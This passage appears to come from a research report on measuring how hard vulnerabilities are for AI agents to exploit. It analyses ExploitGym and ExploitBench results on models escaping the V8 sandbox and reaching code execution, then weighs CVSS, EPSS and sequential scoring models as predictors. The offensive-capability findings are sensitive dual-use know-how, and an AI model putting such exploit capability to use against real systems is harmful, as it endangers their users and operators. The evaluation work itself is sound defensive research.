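The selection causes a more basic problem for anyone who puts these results into a response matrix. With the defences off, seven models each attempted 898 tasks, and 5.9% of the 6,286 attempts succeeded. With the defences on, there were only 369 attempts, and 18.7% succeeded. Comparing these rates directly would wrongly suggest that the defences help attackers. Filling in the missing results as failures avoids this error, but it means assuming about 5,900 results that were never measured. Most of them would probably be right, since defences rarely make a bug easier to exploit, but some would be wrong because an agent that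 was unlucky the first time might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the defences on.

For the second attempts, Wang and colleagues report only successes on the assigned bugs, so the results also don't show what the agents did when they failed. The leading models may have switched to other bugs more often when a defence made the assigned one harder.

### Several defences at once

Wang and colleagues report results only with all the defences off and with all of them on. Without results for randomisation alone or canaries alone, readers can't tell how much of the drop in userspace success came from each, although the abstract describes the experiment as isolating the defences' impact.

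They also can't separate the effect of the defences from that of the type of software. The heap sandbox exists only in V8 and the namespace limits only in Linux, so comparing V8 with the kernel also means comparing different defences. Bug class complicates the comparison further, since canaries detect overwriting in only one part of memory and should matter little for bugs that affect other parts.

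Even if each defence is measured separately, the effects might not add up. When GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit one V8 bug, the researchers found that randomisation and sandboxing had blocked different parts of the exploit. Either might have been enough to stop the agent. If so, the second defence would appear to add nothing once the first was on, although it would have worked by itself.

A better estimate would need results for every task, including those that agents failed with the defences off. It would also need tests of each defence alone and in combination, and repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance. Cost is one likely reason nobody has published this, since repeating GPT-5.5's successes takes 120 runs and one more pass through the whole benchmark takes 898.

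### Evidence from newer models

Later ExploitGym scores from Anthropic and OpenAI are overall results that don't separate tasks with the defences on from tasks with them off. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 on a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a version of the same size. The large rise in scores since May is therefore not direct evidence that agents have become better at dealing with defences.

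Other tests suggest that they have, at least for V8. On ExploitBench, which keeps the defences on, Mythos 5.1 reached full code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%). The same model produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) on Firefox bugs, in a test without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. The two tests also use different browsers and different bugs, and in the Firefox test the model could choose which of many crashes to develop, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the effect of the defences.

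OpenAI's expert-supervised tests come closer to a direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that their build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. In this single case, the additional defences delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. The model would have failed a two-hour test with or without them.

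Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the model solved 86 of 226 challenges overall. The two sets of tests used different targets, and OpenAI let the model use the web and run up to 64 subagents at once, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. How strong a defence appears may therefore depend on how much time and help the agent gets, which is another reason to doubt that a single number could describe its strength.

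## The steps between a crash and code execution

ExploitBench is the best published source on which steps of an exploit are hard for agents, because it records how far each attempt got. ExploitGym scores each attempt only as a success or a failure, so its results don't show where a failed attempt stopped.

### What ExploitBench checks

Nine models each attempted 41 V8 bugs three times. An attempt could last up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly. They gave the agents the patch for each bug and left all of V8's usual defences on.

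The benchmark has 16 flags, each for a capability that the agent must demonstrate. They form five tiers:

- Reaching the code (2 flags): the agent's input makes V8 run the code that the patch changed.
- Triggering the bug (3 flags): the input makes the vulnerable version misbehave, for instance by crashing.
- Engine-level primitives (4 flags): the agent can read or alter V8's own objects and memory, but only inside the sandbox.
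- General primitives (5 flags): the agent can read or write memory outside the sandbox, or can tell where parts of the program are in memory despite address randomisation.
- Control (2 flags): the agent can redirect what the program executes, or can run code of its own.

In a post for Bugcrowd, the security company where he works, Brumley describes what the tiers mean to defenders. A team that sees only a crash typically asks for a fix without giving it high priority. General primitives usually convince the team that the bug is serious, and full control calls for an immediate patch.

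A program awards the flags, with no human or AI judge. For the upper three tiers, it tests the agent's exploit against randomly chosen values. The exploit has to pass three rounds with different memory layouts to earn a flag, so an agent gains nothing by copying an address it saw earlier. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with copied or guessed addresses, none of which earned credit. The three-round requirement also denies credit to exploits that work only some of the time, so the results slightly understate what the agents can do.

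Agents can submit as often as they like and keep every flag they earn, even if a later submission doesn't earn it again. An agent can therefore collect many flags without writing one exploit that earns them all. Reaching code execution ends a run, since an attacker who can run any code no longer needs the lesser capabilities. Some models also stopped before using all their turns.

### How far the models got

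The table shows, for each tier, the number of bugs out of 41 on which each model earned at least one flag. The control tier has two columns because GPT-5.5 earned one of that tier's flags but not the other.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Engine-level primitives | General primitives | Redirected execution | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
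| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the vulnerable code is nearly automatic because the patch shows where it is. The four weakest models rarely or never got from triggering a bug to building a primitive. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 built engine-level primitives on 10 to 16 bugs each but almost never escaped the sandbox. Together, the eight public models built engine-level primitives in 54 cases and went further in two of them.

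In one run, GPT-5.5 earned every flag except code execution. A pass/fail test for code execution would have scored it zero, the same as Haiku 4.5, which never built a primitive.

The tiers are easy to confuse. The table shows that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on 2 of 41 bugs, but Brumley's post puts the figure at around 50%. He may have been thinking of engine-level primitives, which only work inside the sandbox. GPT-5.5 built those on 20 bugs when it ran in Codex CLI.

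### The best-of-three rule

A bug counts towards a tier if any of the model's three runs earned a flag there. Lee and Brumley chose this rule to measure the most each model could do. The rule makes inconsistent successes look more reliable than they are. An agent that succeeds in 50% of runs has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, and one that succeeds in 20% has a 49% chance.

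The rule matters most for the upper tiers, where results vary more from run to run. Mythos Preview built engine-level primitives on 85% of the bugs and in 80% of its runs (99 of 123), so the choice of measure makes little difference for that tier. It gained general primitives on 51% of the bugs but in only 33% of its runs (41 of 123).

More runs would raise the counts further. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 bugs in the standard runs, and on 21 when Cheng and colleagues included three more runs per bug in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up.

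The best-of-three count is reasonable for a defender who expects attackers to try repeatedly. Keeping the three runs separate is better for estimating difficulty, because a bug that an agent exploits in every run is easier than one it exploits in only one.

### Did Mythos Preview meet a boundary?

Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview, unlike the other models, "exhibits no boundary inside the ladder", but they limit this statement to the 21 bugs on which it gained general primitives or better. Selecting only those bugs guarantees a 100% success rate on the step from engine-level to general primitives. The 21 bugs are therefore evidence only about the last step, from general primitives to code execution, which Mythos Preview completed on 18 of them.

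Over all the bugs, Mythos Preview did meet a boundary, and it was the same one that stopped the stronger public models. These are the shares of bugs that went on from one tier to the next, assuming that every bug in a higher tier is also in the one below:

| Step | Mythos Preview | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering the bug → engine-level primitives | 35 of 37 (95%) | 82% to 99% |
| Engine-level → general primitives | 21 of 35 (60%) | 44% to 74% |
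| General primitives → code execution | 18 of 21 (86%) | 65% to 95% |

Mythos Preview got stuck at the sandbox on 14 bugs and at all the other steps combined on nine. The drop at the sandbox is larger when counted by runs, since only 41 of the 99 runs with engine-level primitives (41%) went further. These numbers better fit the description by Cheng and colleagues, who call leaving the sandbox a "capability cliff" and say Mythos Preview was the only model they tested that could do it reliably, which it did on just over half the bugs.

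Mythos Preview still gets past this step far more often than the public models, 60% of the time against 4%. But the obstacle is the same for both, as a difficulty model with a single ability scale would predict.

Turn counts also suggest that no step is far harder than the others. In Lee and Brumley's data, Mythos Preview reached the code at turn 63 on average, engine-level primitives at turn 139, and general primitives at turn 206. This is a much slower rise than the roughly tenfold increase per step that they describe. The averages probably understate how many turns the later steps take, because they leave out runs that would have needed more than 300 turns.

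### What partial progress adds

In the standard runs, the eight public models never reached code execution. All 328 combinations of model and bug therefore have the same pass/fail result, so a difficulty model could not use those results to distinguish them. The tiers show how far the models got, with the bug triggered in 135 combinations and engine-level primitives built in 54.

The tiers also distinguish among bugs that no agent exploited. If the tiers are nested, Mythos Preview's 23 failures consist of three bugs with general primitives, 14 with only engine-level primitives and six with neither. A pass/fail test would give all 23 the same estimated difficulty, as it would for the 708 bugs that no agent exploited in ExploitGym's main runs.

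This helps only if early progress is related to the difficulty of the whole exploit. Some easily triggered bugs can't be exploited, and bugs that rarely cause crashes can be exploitable. Lee and Brumley note that JIT-compiler bugs rarely cause crashes because they make the compiler produce wrong code, which the usual memory checks don't detect.

Measuring partial progress is also less useful if evaluators report only an average. Epoch AI's chart of the ExploitBench results shows the average share of flags that a model earned across its runs. A share of 50% could mean that every run stopped about halfway, or that half the runs succeeded completely and the rest earned nothing. The average also gives the most weight to general primitives because that tier has the most flags.

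Generality Labs packaged a version of Lee and Brumley's benchmark for another testing tool. This version gives any run that reaches code execution the full 16 points, even if the agent never demonstrated some of the lesser capabilities. Without this rule, an agent that went straight to code execution would score lower than one that stopped to collect flags.

GPT-6 Astra has since reached the maximum score on ExploitBench's original bugs, so they can't show whether a later model is better. OpenAI reports scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5.

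### Why flags can't count as separate questions

ExploitBench's 5,904 results, from 16 flags, 41 bugs and nine models, are not independent. An agent that can't get out of the sandbox will usually miss all five flags for general primitives and both flags for control. An ordinary Rasch model, which treats each flag as a separate question, would count that one obstacle as seven failures.

Flags within a tier are also correlated, because an agent can earn several at once from a single breakthrough. The Rasch model assumes independent outcomes, so its margins of error would be much too small.

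An ordinary Rasch model would also misjudge which steps are hard. It would rate code execution as the hardest because that is the rarest flag in Mythos Preview's results. But Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 21 bugs where it had general primitives. When it failed to reach code execution, it was usually because it had not escaped the sandbox.

### Sequential models

Exam researchers have the same problem with questions that students solve in stages. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, gives the example (√49 − 9)³. A student has to work out that √49 = 7, then that 7 − 9 = −2, then that (−2)³ = −8. A student who fails at one step can't try the next.

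The sequential model, which Tutz proposed in 1990, applies the Rasch formula to one step at a time:

P(completing a step, given that all earlier steps succeeded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty of that step)))

The agent's ability is the same at every step, but each step has its own difficulty. A later step can be easier than an earlier one. In √49 − 9, for example, the subtraction comes after the square root but is easier. To find the chance that an attempt stops after a given step, an evaluator multiplies the chances of completing each step up to and including that one by the chance of failing the next, as in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019).

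Here is an invented exploit with three steps and two invented agents:

| | Step 1 (difficulty −1) | Step 2 (difficulty 1) | Step 3 (difficulty 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker agent (ability 0): success among attempts that get to the step | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Weaker agent: success among all attempts | 73% | 20% | 10% |
| Stronger agent (ability 2): success among attempts that get to the step | 95% | 73% | 88% |
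| Stronger agent: success among all attempts | 95% | 70% | 61% |

Step 3 is easier than step 2, even though it has the lowest success rate among all attempts for both agents. The model can show this because it excludes attempts that never reached step 3 when estimating that step's difficulty.

Tutz compares the sequential model with two other models for graded results. The graded response model estimates the chance of reaching at least a given level, so its difficulties have to rise from one level to the next. It could predict how far an agent will get, but its difficulties don't describe the individual steps. The partial credit model estimates how likely an attempt is to end at the higher of two neighbouring levels, given that it ends at one of them. The sequential model suits exploitation better when later steps depend on earlier ones.

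Agents don't always reach ExploitBench's tiers in order. Lee and Brumley write that each tier "strictly enables the next", but they tell the agents that a higher capability doesn't require every lower one. In the successful run they describe in most detail, Mythos Preview built engine-level primitives before it earned the flag for a crash. An evaluator could leave out the triggering tier or use one of the tree-shaped models that Tutz also covers, which allow the steps to branch.

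The later steps also have little data. At most 23 of the 41 bugs have any result for the final step in the standard runs, and nearly all of those results come from Mythos Preview. That is far too little data to estimate a separate difficulty for every step of every bug. Tutz describes a simpler version that gives each question one overall difficulty and adds the same adjustment for a given step in every question. For ExploitBench, that would mean 41 bug difficulties plus a few adjustments, such as one for leaving the sandbox. This assumes that leaving the sandbox adds the same difficulty to every bug, which would be wrong for a flaw in the sandbox itself.

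Sequential models also assume that one ability covers every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro built engine-level primitives on more bugs than GPT-5.5 did, but only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, which it did twice. This could mean that the two steps need different skills, but two successes are too few to tell. If the two models were equally good at escaping the sandbox, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that both successes came from GPT-5.5.

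### Steps required and steps completed

Even a well-fitted sequential model could predict a new bug's difficulty only if the evaluator already knew something about the bug. The evaluator could use the steps an exploit requires, since these depend on the bug and its defences. ExploitBench instead records the steps an agent completed, which also depend on the agent, so one model may earn two flags on a bug where another earns all 16.

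Explaining a bug's difficulty by the number of steps agents complete would be circular. Agents complete more steps on easier bugs, so that number would predict difficulty very well, but only because it is another measure of difficulty.

A defender could still use completed steps for forecasting by running a cheap model on a new bug and using its progress to predict what a stronger model would do. On ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $28 a run and Mythos Preview about $204. Lee and Brumley suggest a similar way to set priorities, in which a bug that yields general primitives within a given number of turns gets attention before one that yields only a crash. They don't test how well one model's progress predicts another's success, and the defender would still need to run an agent on every bug.

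Required steps are much harder to record. Each ExploitBench task lists the flags that apply to it, but an exploit may not need all of them. Someone would have to study each bug and decide which capabilities every exploit for it would need. Exploits for the same bug may take different routes, and a step that looks necessary may only be necessary for the routes people have thought of.

Lee and Brumley report cases in which experienced exploit developers expected much less progress than Mythos Preview made. In one, Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had rejected as too complex to work reliably. For another bug, according to Brumley's post, the model wrote the first exploit for ordinary desktop processors, which the people who reported the bug had not managed to do. A list of required steps written before these runs could have been wrong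 for both bugs.

The 41 bugs may also be too similar for such a list to explain much. They are all in the same engine, with the same defences and the same final goal, so most exploits probably need similar capabilities. If nearly every bug requires leaving the sandbox, that requirement can't explain why Mythos Preview managed it on 21 bugs and not on others. The step may be harder for some bugs than for others, and a column that records only whether it is required would miss this. Researchers would need a wider range of software to estimate the effect of required steps, preferably including programs where an exploit needs only one or two steps.

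GPT-6 Astra's perfect score means that all 41 bugs now have at least one exploit, from which researchers could work out the steps afterwards. For a new bug, researchers can't be sure that a complete route to code execution exists. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 V8 vulnerabilities in its newer version of the benchmark may not permit code execution under the test's conditions.

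## CVSS exploitability scores as a measure of difficulty

A CVSS rating takes much less work to produce than a list of the steps an exploit requires. In a survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work, the median time for an assessment was five minutes (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). Part of the rating is called exploitability, so it is an obvious baseline for predicting which bugs agents can exploit. But that part mostly measures who could launch an attack and under what conditions, rather than how hard the exploit is to write.

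### The version 3.1 formula

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, published version 3.1 in 2019. An assessor chooses a value for each of four metrics, and each value has a fixed weight:

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
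| Privileges required | What kind of account the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50 if the attack affects something beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary, which CVSS calls a change of scope. The exploitability score is then:

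exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Consider two bugs that an attacker can reach over a network, without an account and without anyone else's help. They differ only in attack complexity:

- Low complexity: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9
- High complexity: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.2

A higher score means an easier attack. The possible scores run from 0.1 to 3.9, so the first bug has the maximum.

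The overall base score, from 0 to 10, combines exploitability with impact, which covers the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If both bugs let the attacker do the maximum damage within one security boundary, their base scores are 9.8 (critical) and 8.1 (high). Impact contributes more to these scores than exploitability does, so a researcher who used the base score to measure difficulty would mostly be measuring damage.

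### What the formula measures

Attack vector has the widest range of weights. FIRST gives network bugs a higher score because more people can attack a system over the internet than can physically touch it, which has little to do with how hard the bugs are to exploit.

Attack complexity is only a rough measure of difficulty. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* rates complexity as high if, for example, the attacker has to win a race condition, collect information about the particular target or overcome advanced mitigations. According to a footnote, a high rating implies some extra effort but not how much. An attack that works reliably counts as low complexity, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". An exploit that took a specialist three months to write could therefore get the same rating as one that took ten minutes, provided that both work reliably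 once written.

The formula can also give the same score to very different bugs. Suppose exploiting a bug in a document viewer requires persuading someone to open a malicious file, while exploiting a bug in the Linux kernel requires an ordinary account on the machine. If both have low attack complexity, both score 1.8, because the formula gives the same weight to needing a victim's help and needing an ordinary account. If ExploitGym's userspace and kernel bugs fitted these descriptions, CVSS would rate the two groups as equally exploitable, although Mythos Preview succeeded more than three times as often on the userspace bugs.

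FIRST designed CVSS to give software companies and their customers a standard way to describe a bug's severity, and it may still do that well. A committee assigned metric values and severity levels to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those levels. The weights therefore summarise the committee's judgements of severity, not the results of attempted attacks. Wunder and colleagues cite a critique by Spring and others, who fairly object that the formula lacks an empirical or theoretical justification. But even a well-justified severity formula might not predict who can write an exploit.

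Taking the logarithm of the CVSS exploitability formula turns its product into a sum of weights, much like Fischer's model of difficulty in explanatory item response theory (IRT). The main difference is that Fischer's weights come from test-takers' successes and failures.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers built-in defences that an attacker has to get around, such as address randomisation, and secrets specific to the target, such as an encryption key. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from how the software runs rather than from security measures, such as race conditions or the need to be on the network path between two computers.

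CVSS version 4.0 describes what makes an exploit difficult better than version 3.1 did. Under version 3.1, a bug could get a high complexity rating because of a race condition, a mitigation or both, and the rating alone didn't show which. Version 4.0 separates the two. But under the new definition, attack complexity does not reflect how much time or how many attempts an attacker would need.

FIRST also replaced the formula with a lookup table. The metrics, including optional ones about current threats and the user's own systems, have about 15 million possible combinations of values. FIRST sorted these into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare combinations representing the groups. It used their answers to rank the groups by severity and gave each group a score. A smaller adjustment separates the scores of combinations within a group.

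The grouping undoes some of the benefit of the new metric. Attack complexity and attack requirements together have only two levels in the table, one for bugs with low complexity and no special requirements and one for all other bugs. A bug that requires bypassing a mitigation therefore falls in the same group as one that requires winning a race condition, if their other metrics match. The individual metrics are better than the final score for predicting difficulty.

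The experts were also comparing severity, so their judgments are not evidence about which bugs are hard to exploit. The comparisons may still be a sounder basis for severity scores than a hand-adjusted formula.

### How CVSS compares with the candidate predictors

CVSS has little overlap with bug class, mitigations and primitive steps:

| Feature | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access conditions | Attack vector, privileges and user interaction | The same three, with more detail on user interaction |
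| Timing and other running conditions | One possible reason for high attack complexity | Attack requirements: none or present |
| Mitigations | One possible reason for high attack complexity | Attack complexity: low or high |
| Bug class | Not included | Not included |
| Primitive steps | Not included | Not included |

CVSS scores leave out the bug class, but this is easy to fix because vulnerability databases usually list it next to the score. The treatment of mitigations is a bigger problem. Version 4.0 gives its highest complexity rating, "high", both to a bug protected only by address randomisation and to one protected by randomisation, stack canaries and a sandbox. Defences greatly reduced agents' success in ExploitGym, so differences between them could matter a lot.

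CVSS exploitability scores would probably be almost useless for comparing how hard the bugs in ExploitBench are to exploit. An attacker would normally reach any of these V8 bugs by getting someone to visit a web page, and would then face the same defences. The bugs should therefore have nearly identical exploitability metrics, but Mythos Preview exploited some and not others.

The individual metrics could be more useful across a wider range of software. The Privileges Required metric records whether an attacker needs to log in, and logging in was a major obstacle for the web agents that Liu and colleagues tested. The Attack Requirements metric would identify many of the race conditions that Wang and colleagues give as one reason kernel bugs are hard. A researcher could include both metrics in an explanatory IRT model and estimate their weights from agents' results instead of using FIRST's.

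### What CVE-Bench can and can't show

Results on CVE-Bench suggest that a high CVSS base score doesn't mean agents will find a bug easy to exploit. All 40 bugs in the benchmark have a base score of at least 9.0, the threshold for critical severity. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave three agents built on GPT-4o five attempts at each bug, with up to 30 rounds of action per attempt. The best success rate was 13% without a description of the bug and 25% with one, though the paper's abstract gives the best rate as 13%.

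These rates no longer reflect what agents can do, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. They still show that a near-maximum severity score did not mean a bug was easy for agents of the time to exploit, even among bugs known to be exploitable.

The scores are also coarse. Of the benchmark's 40 bugs, 21 have a base score of exactly 9.8. Under version 3.1, only one combination of metric values produces that score, so all 21 have the same exploitability score of 3.9. They include SQL injection, missing permission checks and flaws that let an attacker create files on the server. Some of these bugs were harder than others, but the exploitability score can't reflect those differences.

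CVSS exploitability could still be related to agents' success. A correlation measures how two things vary together, and those 21 bugs all have the same exploitability score. Scores vary among the other 19, but not over the full range. Under CVSS version 3.1, a bug can't reach a base score of 9.0 unless its exploitability is at least 2.2, so CVE-Bench excludes all the bugs that CVSS rates as hardest to exploit. Agents might have done even worse on those, in which case CVSS would be a better predictor than it appears to be on this benchmark.

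A sample with a narrow range of exploitability scores makes a real relationship look weaker. Suppose the correlation between exploitability and success is 0.5 among all bugs, but the scores in a sample are only 30% as spread out as they are among all bugs. The expected correlation in the sample is then about 0.17. With 40 bugs, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.46, so the researcher couldn't rule out a correlation of zero.

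A fair test needs bugs from the whole range of exploitability scores. The 841 vulnerabilities in the CVE-Genie study might be a better starting point if their CVSS ratings are varied enough, but a researcher would need to separate installation failures from failed exploits. The comparison should also use the exploitability metrics instead of the base score, because differences in impact could hide any relationship between exploitability and the agents' success.

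### Disagreement between assessors

A predictor is also less useful if its value depends on who assigns it. Each participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues rated four vulnerabilities. They had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, but they often disagreed:

- For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose network as the attack vector and 30% chose local.
- For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network.
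- For a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which the attacker's script stays on the website until a victim visits, 58% said that the attack required user interaction.

The agreement coefficient for whether visiting the page counts as interaction was 0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Under FIRST's guidance it does count, but about 30% of participants had never read the documentation.

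These disagreements have a large effect on the exploitability score. If the Acrobat bug has low complexity, needs no account and requires a victim to open a file, it scores 1.8 with a local attack vector and 2.8 with a network one. Changing the attack vector from network to local divides the score by 1.5, almost as much as changing attack complexity from low to high, which divides it by 1.75.

Wunder and colleagues did not analyse agreement on attack complexity because their preliminary survey suggested that complexity depended too much on installation details that participants didn't have. That was reasonable for their study, but it leaves out the metric that matters most here. If assessors need those details to rate complexity, ratings based on short public descriptions may be even less consistent than those in the survey.

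Assessors also change their own ratings over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. These figures probably overstate the usual rate. Of the four vulnerabilities used, the researchers picked two bugs that had caused more disagreement than similar ones in the first survey, and the other two were security shortcomings that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. The severity level also depends on impact, so some of these changes may not have involved exploitability.

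Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Years of using CVSS had no significant effect on how many answers matched FIRST's guidance, although people who consulted the documents while rating did better. In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (2020), Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues compared students with professionals and found that computer science students without security training were less accurate than the other groups. The same researchers reported in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) that experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students who specialised in security.

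Organisations also publish different CVSS ratings for the same vulnerability. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, compares its own CVSS values with those from other organisations. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) shows that the coordination centre CERT/CC matched 228 of 272 metric values, or 83.8%. The vulnerability database VulDB matched 172 of 240, or 71.7%, in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 04/12/2022* (2022). These samples cover only 34 and 30 vulnerabilities. A few mismatches can change a score substantially. For one bug, CERT/CC chose high attack complexity and low required privileges, which gives an exploitability score of 1.6, while NIST chose low complexity and no required privileges, which gives the maximum of 3.9.

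### Language models as assessors

Automated scoring could make ratings more consistent and help with the growing number of unrated bugs. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave six language models the text descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and compared the models' CVSS metrics with the published ones. The table shows how often they matched on the four exploitability metrics:

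| Metric | Always choosing the commonest value | GPT-5 | The other five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 79.0% to 89.4% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 77.7% to 81.9% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 58.5% to 69.7% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 75.2% to 87.9% |

The models did worst, relative to simple guessing, on attack complexity. GPT-5 beat the strategy of always answering "low" by less than one percentage point, and the other five models did worse than that strategy.

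Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is so common, though. Suppose 16 of 100 bugs have high complexity, and a model labels 24 as high, 10 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, below the 84% from always answering "low". But 42% of the bugs it labels as high are high, compared with 16% of all the bugs, so its labels are useful. The models that scored below the baseline may still have picked out some of the complex bugs.

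Even if every rating is correct, the imbalance limits how well the ratings can predict difficulty. Because about 84% of vulnerabilities are rated low complexity, two chosen at random have the same rating 73% of the time. The metric could identify a minority of bugs that are unusually hard to exploit, but it can't rank the majority rated low.

Jafarikhah and colleagues also trained statistical methods to combine the six models' answers. The best combination improved on the best single model by only 0.24 percentage points for attack complexity and by at most 3.08 points for any metric. The researchers conclude that the descriptions often lack necessary details, such as the configuration an attack depends on. Inconsistent published ratings are another likely reason for the small gains. Across all eight base metrics, GPT-5 matched 79% of the published values, between VulDB's and CERT/CC's rates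 of agreement with NIST, although the samples differ. A model can't be expected to match the published ratings much more often than human assessors match each other.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but measuring the improvement takes care. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) warns that many vulnerability descriptions are near-duplicates, sometimes published months apart. If researchers split the data at random, nearly the same text may appear in both the training and test sets. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, found that language models' advantage over older methods was not stable across evaluation periods.

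A model that reproduced every published CVSS rating would still give the same exploitability score to all 21 CVE-Bench bugs rated 9.8. Language models might predict difficulty better if researchers asked them to estimate it directly, as Ge and colleagues did for coding tasks, instead of asking for CVSS metrics.

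## Forecasts of exploitation in the wild

CVSS describes a vulnerability, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. EPSS is much better than CVSS at predicting which bugs attackers will exploit, but a low EPSS score doesn't mean a bug is hard to exploit.

### How EPSS works

FIRST publishes new EPSS scores every day. They come from a machine-learning model trained on past attacks to identify vulnerabilities that attackers tend to exploit. Its inputs include the vendor, the age of the vulnerability, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and public exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). FIRST does not release the model or its data.

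The first version of EPSS had 16 inputs and fitted in a spreadsheet. The third had about 1,500, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now trains the model and whose staff helped create it. Version 4 includes bug class but reduces the hundreds of CWE categories to 22. None of the inputs listed above directly records mitigations or the steps an exploit requires.

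The developers measure accuracy by asking what would happen if a defender fixed every bug above some cutoff. Coverage is the share of exploited bugs that the defender would fix, and efficiency is the share of fixed bugs that attackers did exploit. Empirical Security compared two strategies with similar coverage:

| Strategy | Share of all CVEs to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
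| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix the CVEs with the highest EPSS scores (version 4) | 6% | About the same | 47% |

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises efficiency over all possible cutoffs in a single number. Precision is another name for efficiency, and recall is another name for coverage. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of bugs that attackers exploited. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports 0.779 for version 3 and 0.429 for version 2.

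Version 5, the current one, came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4, in what appears to be the same kind of test. A random ranking would have scored about 0.025. Version 3's higher score isn't directly comparable with version 5's, because the developers tested the two on different vulnerabilities and have since added new sources of attack data.

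### What observed attacks leave out

An agent might take minutes to exploit an easy bug in a plugin that twenty websites use, and fail to exploit a difficult one in a firewall that protects thousands of companies. EPSS could still correctly give the firewall bug the higher score, because attackers have more to gain from it.

Records of attacks also depend on which organisations a security company monitors. Half of all known exploited CVEs never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. A company that monitored 1,000 randomly chosen organisations would have at most an 18% chance of including one where a given one of these CVEs had appeared.

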